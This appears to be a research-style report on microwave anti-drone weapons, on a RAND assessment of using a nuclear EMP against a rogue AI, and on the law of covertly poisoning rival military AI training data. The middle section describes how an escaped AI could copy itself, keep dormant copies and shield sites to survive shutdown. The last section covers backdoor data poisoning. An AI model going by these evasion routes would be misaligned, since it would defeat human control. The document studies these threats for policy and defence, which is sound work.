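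Metal shielding also adds weight, which shortens the flight, and the casing needs openings for the camera and motor wires. Drones that steer themselves or are controlled through a cable may be easier to protect, because they can do without a radio antenna, which is one of the ways microwaves get in. Epirus's announcements don't mention any test against a deliberately shielded drone. If microwave weapons become common, drone makers will have a reason to add shielding, just as jamming gave them a reason to add AI.

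### What else the beam reaches

A beam wide enough to stop a swarm can also reach equipment that the defender wants to keep working. The US Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, warned in GAO's *Science & Tech Spotlight* (2023) that wide-beam weapons affect everything in an area, "whether friend or foe". Distance gives only gradual protection, because the beam doesn't stop at the drone. One experiment in the review by Kim and colleagues found false readings of battery temperature and vertical speed in a drone from 55 volts per metre. If a weapon produces 330 volts per metre at a target 500 metres away, the field falls to 55 only at:

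500 × (330 ÷ 55) = 3,000 metres

Equally sensitive electronics in the beam could therefore malfunction up to three kilometres away. That experiment used a continuous signal, and pulses may have a different threshold. Aiming upwards keeps most of the energy away from equipment on the ground, but not from friendly drones or aircraft.

Epirus says its antennas direct energy only at chosen areas, and the demonstration in which one drone fell while its neighbour flew on partly supports this. But Epirus didn't publish the distance between the two drones. Commanders would need that figure to judge the risk to sites such as a hospital or a civilian car park, and to meet their legal duties to spare civilians.

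The drones themselves also have to land somewhere. Suppose a quadcopter loses power 100 metres up while flying at 20 metres a second. Ignoring air resistance, it hits the ground after:

√(2 × 100 ÷ 9.81) ≈ 4.5 seconds

In that time the drone travels about 90 metres forward. An operator can control roughly where it comes down by choosing when to fire, as Epirus showed with its single drone. That is much harder with 49 drones at once, or with a drone already so close that its momentum will carry it into the target. An explosive charge could also go off on landing.

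Civil aviation is a further problem in the United States, and the worst incidents so far have involved lasers. In February 2026 Customs and Border Protection, the US border agency, fired one near Fort Bliss in Texas at an object that may have been a party balloon. Nobody had coordinated this with the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which closed the airspace around El Paso International Airport. Two weeks later the military used a laser to shoot down a drone that turned out to belong to the same border agency. A microwave weapon would not have prevented either mistake, because the people firing had misidentified the target or failed to tell the right authority.

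The Pentagon and the FAA then tested a laser together at White Sands, and in April the FAA concluded that the lasers tested, with proper safety controls, "do not pose undue risk to passenger aircraft". That conclusion doesn't show that Leonidas is safe for aircraft, because a laser can dazzle a pilot or burn what it hits, while microwaves can interfere with electronics across a wider area. For a base near an airport, the FAA would need to know the beam's field strength at the height and distance of passing aircraft, which depends on power and range figures that Epirus does not disclose.

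## A nuclear pulse against a rogue AI: the RAND assessment

A nuclear explosion high above the Earth can disrupt electronics across much of a continent, far beyond the range of an HPM weapon such as Leonidas. Some people have suggested using one as a last resort against an AI that has escaped human control. Michael Vermeer, a physical scientist at the US research organisation RAND, assessed the idea in *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (November 2025). He sets out four conditions for a nuclear pulse to be worth using and thinks it may be extremely unlikely that a government could meet them all.

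### An AI with no single off switch

Leading AI models already run in several data centres at once. According to Vox, a rogue AI trying to avoid a shutdown would quickly copy itself to the servers it could access. Vermeer told Vox that when experts discuss such scenarios, "people throw out these wild options as viable possibilities".

The paper considers only the most extreme case, in which an AI acting outside human control has spread around the world, or soon will, and threatens people everywhere as well as the survival of the US government. Vermeer supposes that such an AI might keep running without human maintainers. RAND has also run exercises about a global cyberattack by rogue AI agents, which Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues (2025) describe in *Infinite Potential*.

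Vermeer looked for responses that could work worldwide and that the United States could carry out alone at short notice. These criteria exclude most ordinary measures, such as cutting the power to a data centre. They also exclude HPM weapons, which would be hard to use on a global scale.

A nuclear pulse could in principle do both, but Vermeer argues it would make sense only if four things were true. The pulse would have to damage or disrupt enough of the electronics the AI needs. The United States would need enough suitable warheads, and missiles to carry them. The pulse would have to harm the AI's ability to pursue its goals more than it harmed people's ability to survive and fight back. Finally, other nuclear powers would have to refrain from a massive counterattack.

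### How a nuclear explosion makes a pulse

Vermeer takes most of the physics from *The Early-Time (E1) High-Altitude Electromagnetic Pulse (HEMP) and Its Impact* (Savage, Gilbert and Radasky, 2010), a report for Oak Ridge National Laboratory. About 0.1 per cent of the explosion's energy comes out as gamma rays, which resemble X-rays but usually carry more energy. They travel freely through space until they reach thicker air, mostly between 20 and 40 kilometres above the ground, where they knock electrons out of air molecules. The Earth's magnetic field bends the electrons' paths, and the curving electrons form an electric current that gives off radio waves, as the current in a transmitter's aerial does.

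The waves build up into a strong pulse because they travel at the same speed as the gamma rays. Waves from one layer of air reach the next layer just as the gamma rays do, so each layer adds to the pulse. But the collisions also fill the air with loose electrons that conduct electricity and weaken the field. This limits the pulse, so a much bigger bomb doesn't produce a much stronger one.

The pulse carries little energy. Savage and colleagues estimated that the first and strongest part of the pulse from a 500-kiloton bomb contains enough energy in total to power a typical American home for 53 days. This energy can do damage because it arrives in a few tens of billionths of a second.

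That fast part is E1. Engineers commonly assume that it reaches a peak of 50,000 volts per metre in about five billionths of a second. It arrives almost simultaneously everywhere within sight of the explosion. Vermeer would use this part against an AI because it does the most harm to electronics.

Neutrons and scattered gamma rays produce E2, the next part of the pulse. Horton (2019), in *EPRI Electromagnetic Pulse Research Overview*, puts its strength at about 100 volts per metre, similar to the effect of a nearby lightning strike. Horton led this research at the Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI), which studies the grid for power companies, and found that E2 did not threaten high-voltage equipment.

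E3 lasts much longer, up to several minutes. The explosion pushes the Earth's magnetic field out of shape, and the hot debris then rises through it. The resulting field is tiny by comparison, at most tens of volts per kilometre, and has little effect on a laptop. But a long power line adds up the voltage along its whole length. With the field of 35 volts per kilometre that EPRI used, a line 100 kilometres long could pick up as much as:

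35 × 100 = 3,500 volts

This drives a slowly changing current through transformers designed for alternating current. In a later report for EPRI, Birchfield writes that the effects can range from grid voltage collapse to overheated and possibly damaged transformers.

### What the 1962 tests showed

On 9 July 1962 the United States exploded a 1.4-megaton warhead 400 kilometres above the Pacific, in a test called Starfish Prime. In Hawaii, about 1,400 kilometres away, burglar alarms and air-raid sirens went off. Some street lights went out and others came on. A microwave telephone link failed, and so did a radio transmitter used in a scientific experiment.

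The pulse was much stronger than physicists had expected, and it drove some of their instruments off the scale. They worked out the accepted explanation of E1 only afterwards. Once researchers had corrected for distortion by the equipment and the aircraft carrying it, the measurements agreed well with the theory.

Long wires were vulnerable to the pulse. The street lights that failed were wired in strings that normally carried 6.6 amps, and analysts later estimated that they would fail at about 14 amps. The calculated current from the pulse was 140 amps. In the same year, Soviet tests over land knocked out a buried communication line more than 600 kilometres from the point below the explosion, and damaged power-line insulators and diesel generators.

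These tests are a poor guide to how a pulse would affect a modern data centre. Electronics in 1962 used glass valves and heavy metal cases, which withstand far more than chips that run on a few volts, so the damage today could be much worse. Hawaii was also far from the strongest part of the pulse. But most of Hawaii's equipment kept working, and engineers have since learned to protect electronics against surges.

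### Would enough computers fail?

As with a drone's wires in a microwave beam, the voltage is roughly the field strength times the length. At the peak of E1, a conductor one centimetre long picks up:

50,000 × 0.01 = 500 volts

That could destroy a small component, but most computers are indoors, where the field is weaker. Engineers measure shielding in decibels:

shielding = 20 × log₁₀(field outside ÷ field inside)

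A windowless building with metal siding provides about 20 decibels of shielding, according to US government guidelines that Vermeer cites. This cuts the field tenfold, to 5,000 volts per metre, so the same conductor picks up only 50 volts. Brick and concrete provide less shielding, but the reduction is still significant.

In Kim and colleagues' review, pulses caused malfunctions at a few hundred volts per metre and permanent damage at about 15,000. If E1 had the same thresholds, many computers in a metal building directly under the peak would crash, but few would burn out. An AI can recover from a crash once someone or something restarts the machines. The comparison is rough because damage also depends on how long a pulse lasts, and E1 is extremely short.

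Long cables are a bigger danger than the wiring inside a computer. Savage and colleagues calculated that a 100-metre cable lying on the ground would pick up 780 volts on average after an explosion at a height of 75 kilometres, and that a fair number would pick up thousands. They also sent pulses directly into a standard PC and a network switch, which connects computers. The switch stopped working at 2,000 to 2,500 volts and the PC's network connections at 4,500 to 5,000, but both worked again after a restart. The PC's serial port, an older type of connector, failed permanently at 750 volts, while its power input survived 8,000.

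By these figures, a pulse would disable some machines and leave many others working. Data centres may have an advantage over offices because they use a lot of optical fibre, which carries no current if it contains no metal. But they still depend on long power cables and cooling controls.

EPRI's three-year study with 63 utilities found that the electronic relays that protect power lines withstood strong fields better than expected. But the relays failed at lower voltages than expected when engineers sent pulses into them through the cables, and the engineers' models of overhead lines and cables showed higher voltages than expected. A control building with metal on all six sides protected the relays well enough from the field itself. These results suggest that, for a data centre, the cables coming into the building matter more than the servers.

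Few data centre operators seem to have prepared for an electromagnetic pulse. According to Uptime Institute's *Electromagnetic pulse and its threat to data centers*, many have overlooked the risk and taken no protective measures. Tutor and Beaver of the Heritage Foundation, a conservative US think tank, write in The Hill that nobody knows how many data centres are protected, but that most reportedly are not.

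Protecting equipment is not especially difficult, though. ATIS's *EMP/HEMP Resilience* (2026) recommends fitting filters on incoming power and data lines, moving critical equipment towards the middle of the building and removing unused cable. Owners can spread the cost over normal maintenance. WaterISAC's *EMP Shielding Best Practices for Critical Infrastructure* summarises US government advice to keep vital equipment in shielded racks, rooms or buildings.

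Tutor and Beaver want Congress to protect American data centres against an enemy's pulse, but the filters and shielding would also protect a rogue AI running in them. An AI with people or robots working for it could also add protection, starting with the sites it most needed. Vermeer thinks nobody can know how much damage a pulse would do without setting one off, so a government would have to decide without a reliable estimate.

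### How many explosions would it take?

A pulse's field is near its peak over only a small part of the area it reaches. Savage and colleagues calculated that an explosion 75 kilometres up would expose every point within about 970 kilometres to E1, an area of nearly three million square kilometres. The average field over that area was around 5,200 volts per metre, about a tenth of the maximum. Shielding of 20 decibels would reduce that average to 520 volts per metre.

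A higher explosion reaches further but produces a weaker pulse. EPRI used a Los Alamos National Laboratory calculation in which a one-megaton explosion at 200 kilometres produced a field of about 25,000 volts per metre at its strongest point on the ground. The pulse would reach almost eight million square kilometres, about the area of the contiguous United States, but the field would be far weaker across much of that area.

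Vermeer therefore counts only the area that gets more than 75 per cent of the peak field, about 100,000 square kilometres per explosion. That is roughly the size of South Korea. For the contiguous United States, the number of explosions is about:

8,000,000 ÷ 100,000 = 80

Vermeer gives a range of 50 to 100. The true number could be higher, because the area with the strongest field is shaped like a crescent, and crescents don't fit together without gaps or overlaps. As an extreme example, Vermeer also works out what it would take to cover a tenth of the world's 150 million square kilometres of land:

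(0.1 × 150,000,000) ÷ 100,000 = 150

Both figures depend heavily on the 75 per cent threshold. If half the peak field were enough, each explosion would cover more ground and the total would fall. But the shielding figures suggest a higher total, since even 75 per cent of the peak leaves only 3,750 volts per metre inside the metal building.

The United States has several thousand nuclear warheads, so using 150 is possible in principle. The warheads would also need suitable designs and missiles that could deliver them to the right places, and those missiles would no longer be available for deterrence. Each explosion leaves the air full of loose electrons, which would weaken the next pulse, and nobody knows how long the atmosphere needs to recover. If recovery took ten minutes, and only one explosion could take place over the United States at a time, 80 explosions would take about 13 hours,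 during which the AI could move.

Vermeer assumes the United States could handle a shorter list of targets, such as all of one country's data centres. But when a government knows which buildings it wants to shut down, it usually has better options. Authorities could cut the power to a cluster of data centres without exposing an area the size of South Korea to a strong pulse.

### Would the AI suffer more than people?

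A pulse would harm hospitals, water pumps and telephone networks as well as the AI. Luzetsky (2025), in *EMP Hardening of Critical Infrastructure*, explains that damage in one sector spreads to others that depend on it. Vermeer warns that people would need their own computers, communications and electricity to fight any surviving AI. If the AI survived on backed-up systems or through shielded robots, the pulse would mainly have weakened the people fighting it.

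An AI can also survive in a way that people can't, because it can make copies. Suppose it had copies at 1,000 separate sites and the pulse destroyed each with 99 per cent certainty. If the sites failed independently, about ten copies would survive on average, and the chance of destroying them all would be:

0.99¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.00004

The AI could improve its odds by keeping some copies switched off. Savage and colleagues suggest switching off any system if a pulse is imminent and, better still, disconnecting its long cables.

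However, a surviving copy isn't necessarily dangerous, because a large model needs many specialised chips, a lot of electricity and working cooling to run. If a pulse left ten copies on scattered disks but hardly any working data centres, people might have months to find the copies. This is the best argument for using a pulse, but it depends on the AI needing people to rebuild what it lost, and Vermeer's scenario allows for an AI that doesn't.

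The pulse might harm the AI more by cutting off its electricity than by destroying its chips. Vermeer treats damage to the grid mainly as collateral but suggests that future work could examine it as a way to deny the AI power. How well this would work depends on how the pulse would affect the grid, which is disputed.

EPRI (2019) concluded that a single explosion could cause a regional blackout but not a nationwide one, and would damage few large transformers. *EPRI EMP Report & Grid Security*, a summary by the power companies' trade association, EEI, gives the number at risk as 3 to 21. Horton expected recovery to resemble that from earlier blackouts if utilities had protected their equipment against E1.

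The Electromagnetic Defense Task Force, a group of military, government, academic and industry specialists, strongly disagreed. Its *Technical Review of Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI) Report* (2019) warned that policymakers who relied on EPRI's methods would leave the grid without effective protection. EPRI had also studied only the transmission system, and Horton himself cautioned in EPRI Journal's *New EPRI Research Outlines Possible Impacts and How to Protect Against Them* that a pulse "would hit everything". Oak Ridge National Laboratory's *Study probes risks to power plants from electromagnetic pulse* describes one attempt to fill part of that gap.

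Neither view makes the pulse an attractive countermeasure. If EPRI is right, power would return fairly soon for the AI as well as for everyone else. If the task force is right, the AI could lose electricity for a long time, but so could the refrigeration, water pumps and hospitals that people depend on. A country could shift more of the harm onto the AI by protecting essential services first and leaving data centres exposed, but that would take years of planning.

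Grid operators are looking for ways to limit the damage. *Towards Developing Implementable High Altitude Electromagnetic Pulse E3 Mitigation Strategies* (Overbye, Snodgrass and colleagues, 2022) presents measures against E3 that operators could build into the software they already use to run the grid. These measures would make a pulse less harmful to people, but also less useful against an AI.

### Would other nuclear powers strike back?

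The United States would be using nuclear weapons to cripple other countries' infrastructure. Unless governments had communicated beforehand, Vermeer writes, this "would look exactly like a preemptive nuclear strike". Nuclear-armed adversaries, and even partners, might respond in kind. A counterattack could cause the same harm to the United States that the AI was threatening.

A warning by telephone might not help. The other government would have minutes to decide whether to believe it, while a hostile AI might be faking messages. The government would also know that a real nuclear attack could plausibly begin with a pulse, because a pulse could disrupt the radars and communications needed to respond.

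Prior agreement would reduce this danger, but it would also remove most of the reasons for using a pulse, because governments that trusted one another enough to accept nuclear explosions overhead could shut down their own data centres instead. A pulse would be most useful where a country refused to do so or couldn't, but retaliation seems most likely when the country that refuses has nuclear weapons.

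### What Vermeer recommends instead

Vermeer concludes that a nuclear pulse may not be a viable way to counter a rogue AI. The paper still lists it as a last resort, especially against an AI with a robust physical presence. That is in some tension with Vermeer's warning that shielded robots might survive a pulse.

The paper's second option is to shut down the Internet by interfering with its routing or address systems or by disconnecting its main exchange points. This would be very hard to do completely, would hurt people badly, and would contain the AI without removing it. The third option is to release specialised AI programs that use up the rogue AI's computing resources or find and delete its copies. Vermeer thinks this is relatively more likely to work but highly speculative, and the programs might also escape control.

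Since none of these options is reliable, Vermeer calls for research into others and, above all, for preventing such a crisis. Vermeer also urges governments to plan together in advance, so that many local and national responses could happen at once and no country would have to attempt a global one alone.

### What the law says

The 1963 Partial Test Ban Treaty is the clearest legal obstacle. It bars its parties, which include the United States, Russia and the United Kingdom, from carrying out any nuclear weapon test "or any other nuclear explosion" in the atmosphere, in outer space or under water. China and France never joined. The 1996 Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty would ban all nuclear explosions but has not come into force.

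When the US Senate debated the 1963 treaty, the Kennedy administration said the treaty did not restrict the use of nuclear weapons in war. A government could argue that fighting a rogue AI amounts to war, though the administration had wars between states in mind. A party can also withdraw if extraordinary events threaten its supreme interests, but it must give three months' notice, which is far too long in Vermeer's scenario.

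The 1967 Outer Space Treaty forbids states to put nuclear weapons in orbit or station them in space, but on the usual reading it does not forbid a warhead that only passes through space on a missile. The treaty also requires states to have due regard for one another's interests in space. Starfish Prime created an artificial radiation belt that damaged several satellites, so another such explosion at that height would probably breach this duty. The explosions in Vermeer's calculation would take place below 100 kilometres, where they would probably do less harm to satellites. They might not count as being in outer space, because states have never agreed where it begins.

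The UN Charter is a more serious barrier to a pulse over other countries. It forbids states to use force against one another except in self-defence against an armed attack or with the Security Council's authorisation. A country does not become an attacker because its servers hold copies of a rogue AI. Some governments, including that of the US, claim a right to use force against armed groups in a country that is unwilling or unable to stop them, and they might extend that claim to an AI. Many other states reject the claim. Force used in self-defence must also be necessary and proportionate, and blacking out a neutral country would be very hard to justify on those terms.

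The Security Council could authorise a pulse if none of its five permanent members used its veto. All five have nuclear weapons, so their consent would greatly reduce the risk of retaliation. Without the Council's authorisation, a government would probably rely on the International Court of Justice's 1996 advisory opinion on nuclear weapons. The court found that using them would generally violate the law of armed conflict, but it could not decide whether this was true in an extreme case of self-defence, when a state's survival was at stake. Survival is at stake in Vermeer's scenario, but the government would still have to show that it was defending itself against the countries under the pulse.

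A pulse could not be a lawful countermeasure either, because countermeasures may not involve force or target a state that has done nothing illegal.

The remaining argument is necessity, which can excuse an illegal act in an emergency even if the state that suffers did nothing wrong. In its 2001 articles on state responsibility, the UN's International Law Commission limits this plea to acts that are the only way to protect an essential interest from a grave and imminent danger. A classic example is from 1967, when Britain bombed the wreck of the *Torrey Canyon*, a Liberian-flagged oil tanker, to limit an oil spill. The ship was already lost, and nobody protested.

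A nuclear pulse would have much more trouble meeting the commission's conditions. The act must not seriously damage an essential interest of the other states, which clearly includes their power grids. The plea also cannot excuse aggression, and it fails if the state helped to cause the emergency. That would be a particular problem for the United States if the AI had escaped from an American company that the government had failed to regulate.

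## Poisoning a rival state's military AI in peacetime: the legal dispute

Some lawyers are debating the idea of poisoning the data that a rival's weapons learn from, which a government could do years before a war. In *Data Poisoning as a Covert Weapon* (2025), a post on the West Point law blog Articles of War, US Army lawyer Major Aaron Conti proposes that the United States do this in secret. American law has a procedure for approving such an operation, but governments disagree about the international rules that might forbid it, and the laws of war mostly apply only after a war has begun.

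### Covert action under Title 50

Conti wants the United States to corrupt the training data of rivals such as China and Russia so that their models misidentify American equipment. An agency could do this through a cyber intrusion or with help from an insider in the rival's programme. Conti claims only that the corruption would make mistakes more likely, and expects rivals to check their data for tampering.

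The US authority for covertly poisoning a rival state's military AI would come from Title 50 of the US Code, which covers war and national defence. It defines covert action as activity meant to influence political, economic or military conditions abroad while the government hides its role. The president must first sign a written finding that the operation supports identifiable foreign policy objectives and is important to national security. The president must also notify the congressional intelligence committees, normally before the operation starts. In extraordinary circumstances, the president can notify only eight congressional leaders. Congress cannot veto the operation, but it controls the funding.

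Conti proposes that an intelligence agency lead the operation with technical help from the Pentagon, and cites the 2011 raid on Osama bin Laden's compound as a precedent. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act exempts lawfully authorised intelligence activity, so the officers involved would have a protection that the owner of the bicycle site lacks.

A presidential finding may not be necessary, because since 2018 US law has counted many secret military cyber operations as traditional military activities, which fall outside the covert action rules. Conti's route would therefore give the president and Congress more control than they might have if the armed forces acted alone.

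But a presidential finding settles only the domestic question. Title 50 bars it from authorising a breach of the Constitution or a US statute, but that restriction doesn't cover international law. The finding also has no effect on the rights of other countries.

Conti suggests that planners follow, as a matter of policy, three principles from the law of armed conflict that are not binding in peacetime. Distinction would mean poisoning only systems with a military purpose. Proportionality would mean designing any hidden behaviour to appear only in clearly defined military situations, and necessity would mean expecting a concrete military advantage. The experiments of Souly and colleagues lend some support to the idea that a fault can be confined, since their backdoor hardly affected ordinary performance. But they could test their model before and after poisoning it, which an agency couldn't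 do with a rival's.

### Would it be a use of force?

Two law professors, Corn and Jensen (2023), had already concluded in *“Attacking” Big Data* that carefully designed operations might poison China's progress in AI without breaking any rule of international law. Gary Corn had earlier been the senior lawyer at US Cyber Command. They add in a summary of the chapter, Articles of War's *Lieber Studies Big Data Volume*, that they are not advocating such operations.

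Suppose a rival state is training drones to recognise American trucks. A US agency alters a few hundred pictures of those trucks, and a model trained on the pictures often fails to recognise the trucks. The agency might break into a server at the rival's defence ministry and swap in the altered pictures, or it might post them on public websites and wait for the ministry's contractors to collect them.

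Lawyers usually decide whether a cyber operation breaks the UN Charter's ban on force by comparing its effects with those of a physical operation. Articles of War's *Gaps and Seams in the Law of Armed Conflict* (2025) explains that the test in the Pentagon's Law of War Manual is whether the effects would count as force if caused by traditional physical means. Altering pictures destroys nothing physical, and Corn and Jensen think data poisoning is unlikely to meet the test.

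The later effects are harder to judge. Corn and Jensen recall that in the early 1980s the United States supplied the Soviet Union with sabotaged software, which eventually led to a major pipeline disaster. Others have disputed that account. If it is true, the damage came long after the delivery, but bombing the pipeline would plainly have been a use of force. Corn and Jensen also mention Stuxnet, the worm that wrecked Iranian uranium centrifuges. Many people regard it as a use of force, but no state had officially taken that view when they wrote.

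The agency in the example wants only to make the drone miss its target, but a drone that fails to recognise a truck may hit something else. If that happens in a war, the laws of war will govern it. If a patrol drone fires on a bus in peacetime, the rival could argue that the United States had used force indirectly, though it would have to prove that the poisoning caused the mistake. The agency would also struggle to predict such accidents. Articles of War's *The Impact of AI-Enabled Capabilities on the Application of International Law* (2026) reports that legal and technical experts at a workshop agreed that the effects of feeding misleading data to an adversary's AI could be hard to foresee.

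If poisoning did count as force, the United States could hardly justify it as self-defence. Corn and Jensen think China's development of AI is extremely unlikely to amount to an actual or imminent armed attack.

### Would it coerce the rival?

Operations that fall short of a use of force may still break the rule against intervention. Corn and Jensen, following the International Court of Justice, explain that a prohibited intervention must be coercive and must concern matters that international law leaves each state to decide for itself.

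A state's weapons are clearly among those matters. In its 1986 judgment on US support for rebels in Nicaragua, the court held that no rule limits how heavily a state may arm itself unless that state has accepted one. *China Releases Position Paper on Global Cyber Governance* (2026), from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, makes the broader claim that every country has the right to choose its own path for developing AI. A defence ministry's collection of pictures fits easily under either principle, but a private company's data may not, and Corn and Jensen think that difference could matter.

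Coercion is harder to show. For Corn and Jensen it depends on the poisoner's intent, and an operation may be coercive if it aims to dictate the other state's actions or deprive it of some protected power. A government that threatens to keep spoiling a rival's data until the rival gives up its drones is clearly trying to coerce it. The agency in the truck example wants the rival to keep using the drones and suspect nothing, which looks more like deception. In *The AI Sovereignty Paradox*, Kurosaki (2026), a Japanese professor of international law, applies similar reasoning to the British understanding of the rule. On this view, secretly manipulating training data leaves the other government free to choose its own policy.

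However, secrecy doesn't rule out coercion. Secretly altering the results of another state's election is the standard example of prohibited intervention, and it also works best if nobody notices. The rival could argue that it chose to have drones that recognise American trucks, and that the agency took away its power to carry out that choice. This argument seems reasonable when applied to a military dataset, although a fault that makes some drones less accurate is much less serious than a stolen election.

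Conti's reasoning strengthens the case that poisoning is coercive. One benefit Conti expects is that mistrust of targeting software might force a rival to return to slower human decisions. An agency with that aim is trying to change how another state runs its armed forces, which is closer to coercion than hiding trucks is.

Governments have not agreed on when a cyber operation becomes coercive. In the United Nations' *Substantive Plenary Session of the new Global Mechanism* (2026), a transcript of a July meeting on cyber security, New Zealand says this threshold is "less settled" than the rule itself.

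### Is sovereignty a rule that a state can break?

Sovereignty is a state's authority over its own territory, including the computers there. Governments disagree about whether violating it is illegal in itself. Some treat it as a binding rule, like the rule against intervention. Others see it only as the principle behind such rules, so they consider an operation lawful if it breaks none of them. Corn defended the second view in a 2017 article with Robert Taylor, and it is consistent with Corn and Jensen's conclusion that no international rule makes cyber sabotage illegal as such.

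Kurosaki describes several positions on when a cyber operation violates sovereignty. France and the African Union, which represents 55 states, hold that any unauthorised access to another state's computer systems is a violation, even if it does no harm. Most Western governments accept sovereignty as a rule but find a violation only where there is physical damage, loss of functionality or interference with inherently governmental functions. That test comes from the Tallinn Manual 2.0, a study by international experts, and Costa Rica mentioned the same effects at the UN meeting in July. The United Kingdom does not accept that the rule exists yet. The United States has said only that a cyber operation may violate international law in certain circumstances.

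Other states fall between these positions. According to Digital Watch's *Three nations outline cyber law views ahead of UN talks*, New Zealand does not think sovereignty prohibits every unauthorised intrusion, while Thailand holds that sovereignty applies in full and that an operation well short of force can still be illegal.

If the agency broke into the ministry's server, France and the African Union would treat the break-in as the violation, whatever happened to the pictures. The outcome under the Tallinn test is less certain. Someone could argue that a model with a backdoor loses functionality the moment it is poisoned, but as Kurosaki points out, nobody can demonstrate the loss until the fault appears, possibly years later.

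Kurosaki sees the same difficulty with governmental functions, because the rival would have to trace a long path from the poisoning to any eventual harm. That may be too pessimistic about weapons data. The Tallinn Manual counts important national defence activities among these functions. An agency that alters a defence ministry's training images arguably interferes with national defence at once, before any drone fails to detect a truck.

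If the agency only posts its pictures on public websites, it has not entered anyone's system, so even the strict French and African position may not cover it, just as the American offence of unauthorised access doesn't cover the owner of the bicycle site. This weakens Kurosaki's argument that the strict position suits AI best because it protects a state from the moment of intrusion. Kurosaki cites research showing that an attacker could have poisoned parts of the data behind major AI models for as little as 60 dollars, without breaking into the developers' computers.

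The American position also has a drawback for the United States. If Washington maintained that poisoning a rival's data was legal, it could hardly call the same act illegal when the rival did it. Conti concedes that the United States is particularly vulnerable because it relies on open-source, commercial and foreign data. Kurosaki points out that Washington now treats AI models as national security assets, and that 24 countries have signed its Pax Silica declaration on protecting sensitive technology from undue access, influence or control. Yet Washington has never said which rule a foreign government would break by poisoning American data.

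Covert operations are unlikely to settle the dispute, because custom, the unwritten part of international law, develops from what states do in the belief that the law allows or requires it. Kurosaki, again citing the Nicaragua judgment, explains that a state does not weaken a rule by breaking it while denying the act. An unacknowledged American poisoning campaign would therefore do little to establish that such campaigns are legal.

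### Why lawful countermeasures are a poor fit

Poisoning needs special justification only if it breaks one of these rules, in which case the United States could try to defend it as a lawful countermeasure. The International Law Commission's 2001 articles set out the conditions, which most governments accept at least in part as customary law. The other state must already have wronged the state that responds, and the response must aim to make it stop or make amends. The response must be proportionate to the injury, and its effects must be reversible as far as possible so that normal legal relations can resume. It must end once the other state has complied.

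Building military AI does not usually wrong another state. Corn and Jensen conclude that China's AI research is in most cases not a prohibited intervention, so the United States could not justify a response under the law of countermeasures.

A rival's poisoning of American data might be the wrong that would justify countermeasures, but the United States would have to prove who did it. RAND's *Adversarial artificial intelligence* (2026), a study for the British Foreign Office, found that attribution is difficult and that people may be unable to tell an attack from an ordinary malfunction. The United States would also have to say which rule the rival had broken. In Kurosaki's example, an adversary poisons data shared within AUKUS, the defence partnership between Australia, Britain and the United States, whose members tested AI on linked drones in 2023. Britain would have no clear basis for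 countermeasures because it does not accept that such an act violates sovereignty.

Secrecy is a further difficulty, because a countermeasure is meant to persuade the other government to change its behaviour, and it can't do that if the government doesn't know about the poison. The 2001 articles normally require the injured state to give notice first, with an exception for urgent steps. The United Kingdom has argued that a state need not always warn before a cyber countermeasure. Even without a warning, though, the other government has to learn of the measure eventually for it to have any persuasive effect.

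Proportionality requires some idea of how much harm the response will do. In 1997 the International Court of Justice held that Czechoslovakia had gone too far by diverting most of the Danube after Hungary abandoned a joint dam project. The judges could assess what Hungary had lost, but an agency that poisons pictures can't know in advance how many models will learn from them or how often those models will fail. If the rival had tampered with one American supply database, causing faulty recognition in one type of drone might be a proportionate response. But the same poison would do far more harm if the rival also used the pictures to train its air defences.

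The articles require countermeasures to be reversible only as far as possible, which makes the requirement easier to meet. The agency could keep a list of the altered pictures and hand it over when the dispute ended. The rival could then delete those pictures and retrain its models, or go back to an older version. But it would have to trust a list supplied by the government that had poisoned its data. The harm would also continue during retraining, after the reason for the countermeasure had gone.

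The list also wouldn't repair drones that the rival had already sold to a third country. The poison would then affect a state that had done nothing wrong, and the law of countermeasures doesn't excuse breaking obligations to such a state.

Kurosaki mentions two other options for a state that can't use countermeasures. One is retorsion, meaning unfriendly but legal acts such as imposing sanctions or expelling diplomats, which do not require a prior wrong. The other is a plea of necessity, which would probably fail because a hidden fault that may not appear for years is hardly an imminent danger.

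### White's appeal to the Martens Clause

In an Articles of War article, Samuel White considers what protects civilians if none of these rules prevents the poisoning. International humanitarian law (IHL) usually starts to apply when an armed conflict begins. White argues that a later war does not bring the earlier poisoning under IHL, even if the harm occurs during the fighting. Human rights law may help where a state can foresee harm to civilian systems. But White considers it a weak restraint because it protects individuals, applies only partly outside a state's territory, and still requires someone to identify the state responsible.

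White compares data poisoning with contaminating an armoured vehicle's petrol, which soon makes the vehicle break down but has few consequences for civilians. Poisoned data can do much wider harm because civilian and military systems share so much data. Homeland Security Newswire's *The Data Is the Target* explains that military decision software generally works better with more data, which encourages armed forces to combine their own intelligence with commercial and open-source information. The Articles of War workshop report describes how one poisoned language model could also mislead other systems and people that rely on its answers, with the source becoming harder to find at each step.

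In the truck example, pictures swapped inside a closed military archive might affect only the ministry's own models, but poisoned pictures on public websites could end up in the training data for civilian cars' driver-assistance software. If the poison spread to related concepts, as Nightshade's does, that software might become worse at recognising ordinary trucks.

For cases like this, White turns to the Martens Clause, named after Fyodor Martens, a Russian delegate to the 1899 Hague peace conference. The clause provides that in cases not covered by treaties, people remain protected by international law derived from custom, the laws of humanity and the demands of public conscience. Lawyers have never agreed on how much this adds. White reports that some regard it as little more than a tautology, while others read it as a principle or even a source of obligations.

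White wants the Martens Clause to guide restraint before a war. White relies on the clause's reference to cases not covered by treaties, and on the 1996 advisory opinion on nuclear weapons, in which the International Court of Justice used the clause to deal with new military technology. Under this approach, a planner would ask whether harm to civilians is foreseeable, whether civilians depend on the data, and whether anyone could detect and undo the damage. An agency that followed it would probably reject the public-website method, because the agency could not control who collected the pictures.

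The orthodox objection, which White sets out, is that the clause is part of the laws of war and applies only when they do, so it doesn't cover peacetime poisoning if those laws don't. The wording supports this, because the 1899 text protects "the inhabitants and the belligerents", and without a war there are no belligerents. The 1996 opinion does little to answer the objection, since its passage on the clause concerned the use of nuclear weapons in armed conflict.

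There is also a practical objection that armies spend much of peacetime preparing for war, so a clause that restricted data poisoning might also restrict spying, camouflage and weapons research, which states have not agreed to. White could reply that poisoned data spread to civilians in a way that camouflage doesn't. That is a reason to create a new rule, but it doesn't show that the old clause already restricts poisoning.

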